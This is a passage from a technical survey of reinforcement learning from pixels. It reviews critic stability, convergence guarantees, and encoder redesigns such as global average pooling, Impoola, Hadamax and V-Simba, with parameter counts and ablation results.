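If the bin centres are whole numbers, for example, a target of 2.3 can become a probability of 0.7 on bin 2 and 0.3 on bin 3. Another option is to spread the target more smoothly over several neighbouring bins.

The gradient of the squared error is proportional to the error, so a target that is off by 50 produces a gradient 50 times larger than one that is off by 1. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each bin's logit is q − p, which always lies between −1 and 1. This limits the effect of any single bad target. The estimates also cannot leave the range that the bins cover, so they cannot diverge to infinity, though they can still drift to the end of the range and stay there.

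Farebrother and colleagues report large improvements in performance and in how well agents scale to bigger networks. Their experiments covered several kinds of network, on tasks that included Atari games from pixels and robotic manipulation. They attribute the gains to more expressive features and better handling of noisy and changing targets. They offer no convergence proof and leave the theory of how the loss behaves in training to later work.

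### What the guarantees cover

| Method | Tested from pixels | Convergence guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Target network with a weight penalty (Zhang and colleagues) | No | Linear critic on fixed features |
| Periodic target network (Fellows and colleagues) | No | Any smooth network, but only near a solution where the loss curves upwards |
| Periodic and soft targets in Q-learning (Lee) | No | Linear critic on fixed features |
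| Layer normalisation (Gallici and colleagues) | Yes, Atari | One wide hidden layer and the last layer |
| Batch normalisation (Bhatt and colleagues) | No | None |
| Batch and weight normalisation (Palenicek and colleagues) | No | None |
| Classification loss (*Stop Regressing*) | Yes, Atari and others | None |

The linear results would apply to the critic's last layer if the encoder were frozen. Fellows and colleagues' theorem could in principle cover a trained convolutional encoder, but nobody has shown that the loss of such a network meets the curvature condition. The layer-normalisation proof depends on the hidden weights mattering less as the layer widens. A convolutional filter applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so the argument does not transfer directly to convolutional layers.

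The proofs show that estimates settle instead of growing, but this doesn't rule out self-overfitting. The failed critic in Cetin and colleagues' offline experiment had estimates of ordinary size. Layer normalisation limits the length of the feature vector but not its direction, so an encoder can still give two nearly identical images very different features and fit separate noisy targets to them. DrQ-v2 has normalised features and slowly updated critic heads, but it still needed random shifts to learn Cheetah Run.

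## 2025 to 2026: rebuilding the visual encoder and its link to the value head

Cetin and colleagues blamed the convolutional encoder, and Ma and colleagues blamed the critic head. Since 2025, several groups have blamed the connection between the two. Most agents that learn from pixels flatten the encoder's feature maps into one long vector and pass it to a fully connected layer. This layer often holds most of the network's weights, and agents usually learn better when it is smaller. Some of these improvements appear in agents that train only on their own recent data, so it is disputed whether they have much to do with the deadly triad.

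### How flattening multiplies the weights

The Impala encoder, a 15-layer convolutional network from 2018, is a common choice for agents that play games. It has three blocks, each of which halves the height and width of its input. In the basic version, the last block outputs 32 feature maps and the next layer has 256 units. Procgen's standard images are 64 by 64 pixels, which makes each final map 8 by 8. The fully connected layer needs one weight for every pairing of an input number with a unit:

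8 × 8 × 32 × 256 = 524,288

At 112 by 112 pixels the maps are 14 by 14, and the count triples:

14 × 14 × 32 × 256 = 1,605,632

The convolutional layers reuse the same filters across the image, so their number of weights does not depend on image size. Only the link from the flattened features to the value head needs more weights for larger images, in proportion to the number of pixels.

Global average pooling replaces each feature map F with a single number, its average over all H × W positions:

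g = (1/HW) Σ F(i, j)

The next layer then receives 32 numbers and needs 32 × 256 = 8,192 weights at any resolution.

Pooling also changes the gradients that reach the encoder. Flattening lets neighbouring positions receive opposite gradients, the pattern that Cetin and colleagues blamed for self-overfitting. Average pooling weights every position in a map equally, so all positions receive the same gradient. The normalised discontinuity score of these gradients is therefore zero, which makes them smoother than those A-LIX produces. The pooling studies did not measure this score, so nobody has shown that smoother gradients account for their results.

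However, averaging discards location. A map that detects an enemy has nearly the same average whether the enemy is on the left or the right. The network can recover some of this information because each output of the Impala encoder responds to a window 141 pixels wide and the encoder's filters can detect the image's borders.

### Locating the problem in Rainbow

Deep reinforcement learning agents often perform worse with larger networks. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why by training Rainbow with the Impala encoder on 20 Atari games, with five runs of 200 million steps per game. When they made every layer four times as wide, scores fell. Many units in the fully connected layers were dormant, but few in the encoder were. They then widened only the first fully connected layer, which links the encoder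 to the value head, until the network had as many parameters as the fully widened one. Scores fell by almost the same amount, so enlarging this link was enough to cause the drop.

Pruning and tokenisation, two earlier remedies for large networks, also shrink the link between the encoder and the value head. Pruning removes the smallest weights during training. Tokenisation treats the numbers at each position in the encoder's output as a separate item and processes all the items with the same weights. Sokar and Castro found that pruning and two other sparse methods worked better when applied only to the link than when applied to the whole network.

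Global average pooling was simpler and did better still. After 100 million steps, it had outscored pruning, tokenisation, weight decay and layer normalisation. It also helped:

- on all 60 games in their full Atari set;
- at higher replay ratios;
- with DQN's original three-layer encoder;
- with Rainbow on Procgen and DER on Atari 100k.

Adding another fully connected layer lowered the flattened network's scores but not the pooled network's. Global max pooling, which keeps each feature map's largest value, did worse than global average pooling.

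One of Sokar and Castro's experiments suggests that the number of weights is only part of the explanation. When they made the encoder deeper but kept the wide fully connected layer, scores rose greatly. They conclude that the link should be well structured as well as small, meaning that the features it carries are already fairly abstract.

Rainbow and DER learn off-policy from a replay buffer and bootstrap after 3 and 10 steps respectively, so these experiments contain all three elements of the deadly triad. Sokar and Castro tracked scores, dormant units and the size of the features but did not report value estimates, so it is unclear whether the large networks diverged.

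### Impoola

Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, found the same remedy through a programming mistake. They meant to prune a whole Impala network, but their code shrank only the layer after the flattening step to a tiny fraction of its size, and the agent still played well. That layer held 83.76% of the network's 626,256 parameters. They replaced the flattening step with global average pooling and called the result Impoola.

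The main experiments used PPO on all 16 Procgen games, with five runs per game. The agents trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each game and then played levels drawn from the full range. With twice the basic number of filters, Impala has 1,441,680 parameters and Impoola has 409,488. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher than the largest Impala network and had 35% fewer parameters.

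The two encoders scored almost the same on the training levels, so most of Impoola's advantage came from generalising better to new levels. In a harder setting with 1,000 training levels, Impoola also did better on the training levels. It kept its advantage when the agents trained on unlimited levels, and in a separate test with DQN.

Trumpp and colleagues suggest that Impoola generalises better because it is less sensitive to position. In the game Bigfish, they moved the characters across a fixed background and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. The changes were large with Impala and small with Impoola. In Coinrun and Ninja, where the camera follows the player's character, Impala learned faster at first. Pooling each feature map to a 2-by-2 grid, which keeps rough positions, matched Impala in such games and performed between Impala and Impoola in the others.

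This is close to the invariance explanation for random shifts. Cetin and colleagues doubted that explanation for the DeepMind Control Suite because its camera stays fixed relative to the body. By the same reasoning, reduced sensitivity to position should help less in the Control Suite than in Bigfish. Any benefit from smoother gradients would not depend on the camera.

### Sharper images

Flattening should do more harm as images get larger, because the link grows with them. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* by rendering Procgen at five sizes from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels, with the same field of view. They trained PPO with both encoders at two, three and four times the basic width, again with five runs per game. A score of 0 is random play and 1 is the best possible.

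Impala's score peaked at 0.527 with 80-by-80 images and fell at higher resolutions. Impoola's score kept rising up to 112 by 112, where it reached 0.674, 28% above Impala's best. These two scores come from different resolutions, so the 28% combines the effects of pooling and sharper images. Impoola's best score was about 18% above its own score at the standard resolution and half the width, which implies a score of about 0.57 there, still about 8% above Impala's best.

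The biggest improvements came in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and Starpilot. Training took about 2.7 times as long at 112 by 112 as at 64 by 64. Pooling did not reduce this time, because the convolutional layers do nearly all the arithmetic.

The 2026 study also tried other ways to repair Impala at a resolution of 96 by 96:

- **A narrower layer.** Cutting the fully connected layer from 256 units to 50, the size that DrQ-v2 uses, lowered scores on training levels but raised them on new ones. Adding DrQ-v2's layer normalisation and tanh activation helped further.
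- **A fourth block.** This halves the height and width of the maps again and makes the network deeper. It did best of these variants, though not as well as Impoola.
- **Larger filters.** These let each output respond to more of the image but leave the link the same size. They lowered scores at 64 by 64 and gave no advantage at 96 by 96.

A smaller link therefore seems to act as a regulariser. DrQ-v2 already does this in part with a 50-unit layer, but that layer takes 39,200 inputs and so needs 1.96 million weights.

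Sokar and Castro found dormant units mostly in the fully connected layers of Rainbow, whereas Trumpp and colleagues, in the 2026 study, found them building up in Impala's early convolutional layers as resolution rose. The share of dormant units in the fully connected layer was about the same for both encoders. Trumpp and colleagues suspect that the oversized fully connected layer disrupts the gradients reaching the early layers. That would fit Cetin and colleagues' view that the encoder's problems start in the layer after it.

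### Hadamax keeps the wide link

Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet (2025), in *Hadamax Encoding*, redesigned the three-layer encoder of PQN, the Q-learning agent without a target network. They made three changes:

1. Max pooling shrinks the feature maps, where the original encoder moves its filters several pixels at a time.
2. Each convolutional layer has two parallel copies with separate weights, and the network multiplies their outputs number by number. This is called a Hadamard product.
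3. GELU, a smoother activation that lets small negative values through, replaces ReLU.

Across all 57 Atari games, with five runs each, the new agent's median score after 200 million frames was 80% higher than PQN's. The agent passed Rainbow's published score after about 90 million frames. The same encoder improved C51, a DQN variant that predicts a distribution of returns, by about 70% on ten games. It improved DQN and Rainbow by 20% and 30%, respectively, on three games. When the researchers removed one change at a time in shorter runs, removing max pooling hurt performance most and removing GELU hurt it least.

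Sokar and Castro cite Hadamax as independent support for pooling, but its published code pools only within small windows and then flattens the maps. For the 64-by-64 images the Hadamax paper specifies, the link to the value head has 8 × 8 × 64 × 512 = 2,097,152 weights, four times as many as basic Impala. Kooi and colleagues argue against averaging at this point because a value function should respond strongly to the most important features, and averaging dilutes them.

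A wide link therefore does not always hurt performance seriously. It may do little harm in PQN because PQN normalises its layers, including the one after the flattening step. Network size does not predict the results well either. With PQN's settings unchanged, the deeper Impala encoder scored below PQN's own encoder in most games.

Position matters more in some tasks than in others, and a robot needs to know where an object is to grasp it. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) compares ways of pooling the output of one residual network on robot-manipulation tasks. Its results favour spatial softmax, which turns each feature map into the coordinates of its strongest response. The output is about as compact as that of average pooling, but it records where things are.

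### V-Simba

The most thorough redesign for control from pixels is V-Simba, which Kim and colleagues published in August 2026. They found that both the Impala encoder and DrQ-v2's network were unstable on the dog task, whether trained with SAC or DDPG. DrQ-v2's features also became too similar from one image to the next, so the critic had less information for telling states apart.

V-Simba adds four main stabilisers to SAC:

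- **Layer normalisation**, starting with the input image and repeated throughout the encoder, actor and critic.
- **A weight penalty**, which prevents the weight growth that slows learning in normalised networks.
- **A distributional critic**, which outputs probabilities for 101 possible values between −5 and 5 and trains with a classification loss.
- **Reward normalisation**, which keeps the returns on a similar scale across tasks.

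To scale rewards, the agent keeps a running discounted sum of past rewards, G ← γG + r, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of G. If that standard deviation is 0.05, a reward of 0.01 becomes 0.2. Small rewards are then larger relative to the critic's initial noise, but a reward of zero stays zero.

The network also has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that gradients can bypass the layer. To save computation, Kim and colleagues designed the encoder to shrink the image quickly to 32 maps of 5 by 5. The link therefore carries 800 numbers, 49 times fewer than the 39,200 in DrQ-v2, and this link is the connection identified in the other studies as the problem. Kim and colleagues did not test a version with a wide link, so some of the improvement may come from the narrower one.

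Kim and colleagues do not organise their design around the visual deadly triad, but its parts correspond to the three conditions from 2022 as follows:

| Part of V-Simba | Condition it addresses |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, weight penalty, narrow link | Unregularised convolutional encoder |
| Random shifts, kept from DrQ-v2 | Unregularised convolutional encoder |
| Reward normalisation | Small early rewards, but not sparse ones |
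| 3-step returns, kept from DrQ-v2 | Small and sparse early rewards |
| Distributional critic | Sole reliance on the TD loss, but only partly: it changes the form of the loss without adding a second task |

The agent still has no reconstruction or prediction task, so the first condition mostly remains. V-Simba's success suggests that an agent can do well despite it. Every version keeps random shifts, so the study does not show whether the new network could replace them, as A-LIX did.

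### Results on 29 tasks

Kim and colleagues tested V-Simba with one set of hyperparameters for a million environment steps per task, with five runs each:

- **Eleven medium control tasks.** V-Simba beat DrQ-v2 by a wide margin and also passed TD-MPC2, which learns a predictive model and plans with it. It did about as well as MR.Q.
- **Seven hard control tasks, with dog and humanoid bodies.** It was again competitive with MR.Q, but neither agent fully solved them.
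- **Three Adroit tasks with sparse rewards.** V-Simba did well on all three, while DrM failed to learn useful behaviour, although it also received readings from the robot's sensors.
- **Eight Meta-World tasks.** It matched or beat the best baselines, with almost perfect success on two tasks where earlier agents failed in some runs.

V-Simba has 5.0 million parameters, compared with DrQ-v2's 7.2 million, and trains in 4.8 hours instead of 5.4. Many of the baseline scores come from earlier papers that used 3 to 10 runs, so small differences between agents are unreliable.

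The ablations removed one component at a time, with three runs per task. In the table, control scores are returns divided by 1,000, and the other scores are success rates.

| Version | 18 control tasks | 3 Adroit tasks | 8 Meta-World tasks | All 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full V-Simba | 0.467 | 0.725 | 0.668 | 0.549 |
| No weight penalty | 0.452 | 0.591 | 0.513 | 0.492 |
| No normalisation layers | 0.442 | 0.694 | 0.497 | 0.492 |
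| No input normalisation | 0.401 | 0.612 | 0.642 | 0.502 |
| Ordinary regression critic | 0.441 | 0.591 | 0.576 | 0.504 |
| No reward normalisation | 0.439 | 0.683 | 0.599 | 0.519 |
| No residual connections | 0.453 | 0.623 | 0.618 | 0.526 |

Every removal lowered the overall score, but by at most 0.057. This is less than the margins of error (0.06 to 0.08), so the table cannot rank the components. The true gaps may be slightly larger, because the overall scores for the reduced versions are about 0.01 higher than the task-weighted averages of their own columns. No single component seems essential, perhaps because several have overlapping effects. For example, the weight penalty and normalisation both limit how large the network's internal numbers can become.

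These two components also resemble those used in the proof that layer normalisation can stabilise TD learning without a target network. V-Simba does not test that result, because it keeps a slowly updated target critic and its encoder is much more complicated than the network in the proof.

### Encoder trouble without off-policy data

The studies differ in how far their training data depart from the current policy:

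| Study | Agent | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Sokar and Castro | Rainbow, DER | Replay buffer, off-policy |
| Trumpp and colleagues, 2025 | PPO, with one DQN test | On-policy for PPO |
| Trumpp and colleagues, 2026 | PPO | On-policy |
| Kooi and colleagues | PQN, with tests on C51, DQN and Rainbow | Recent and slightly off-policy for PQN |
| Kim and colleagues | SAC | Replay buffer, off-policy |

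In the two Procgen studies, PPO played 64 copies of a game at once, collected 256 steps from each, trained on those steps three times and then discarded them. Flattening still lowered scores, so the harm from a wide link does not require off-policy data. This fits Cetin and colleagues' offline experiment, where a critic failed while evaluating the same policy that collected its data.

The PPO agents also lack the first condition of the visual triad, because their actor and critic share an encoder, and both the policy loss and the value loss train it. They are therefore not clear examples of either triad, though they still have some of the same difficulties. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) lists three reasons why PPO's learning problem keeps changing: the agent visits different states as it improves, the true values change with the policy, and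 the targets bootstrap from the agent's own estimates. Within one batch, however, the problem stays fixed.

*No Representation, No Trust* (2024) reports that the features of PPO, an on-policy algorithm, can collapse into fewer independent directions on Atari and MuJoCo. PPO's limit on how far each update may change the policy then stops working, and performance collapses without recovering. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines plasticity loss under several kinds of changing data. These failures resemble those in off-policy agents, but they are not evidence of diverging values.

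### Scaling, optimisation or the triad

Arguably, the new designs mainly make large networks easier to train. Global average pooling, residual connections and normalisation were all standard in image classification, which involves no bootstrapping. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) attribute the trouble with large networks to changing learning problems combined with poor gradient flow caused by the architecture. Their changes to gradient flow kept performance strong across a range of depths and widths for several kinds of agent.

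The Procgen results fit this account best. On the easier setting, both encoders mastered the training levels about equally well but differed on new levels. That looks like ordinary overfitting to a limited set of images. An agent whose critic had fitted its own noise would probably have played the training levels badly too.

The explanation is less complete for agents that rely on TD learning. Their learning problem keeps changing partly because they bootstrap, so an optimisation problem and a triad problem can be the same problem. Sokar and Castro found that pooling helped when Rainbow made more updates per step, which is when an agent depends most heavily on old data and its own estimates. Poor gradient flow would also do more harm in that setting, so the result does not favour either explanation.

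Scores, dormant units and the sharpness of the loss cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Cetin and colleagues' critic had a low loss and plausible values but failed to predict the actual returns. To detect that failure in the newer networks, researchers would need to compare value estimates with actual returns early in training, with and without pooling and with random shifts switched off. None of the five studies in the table made this comparison.
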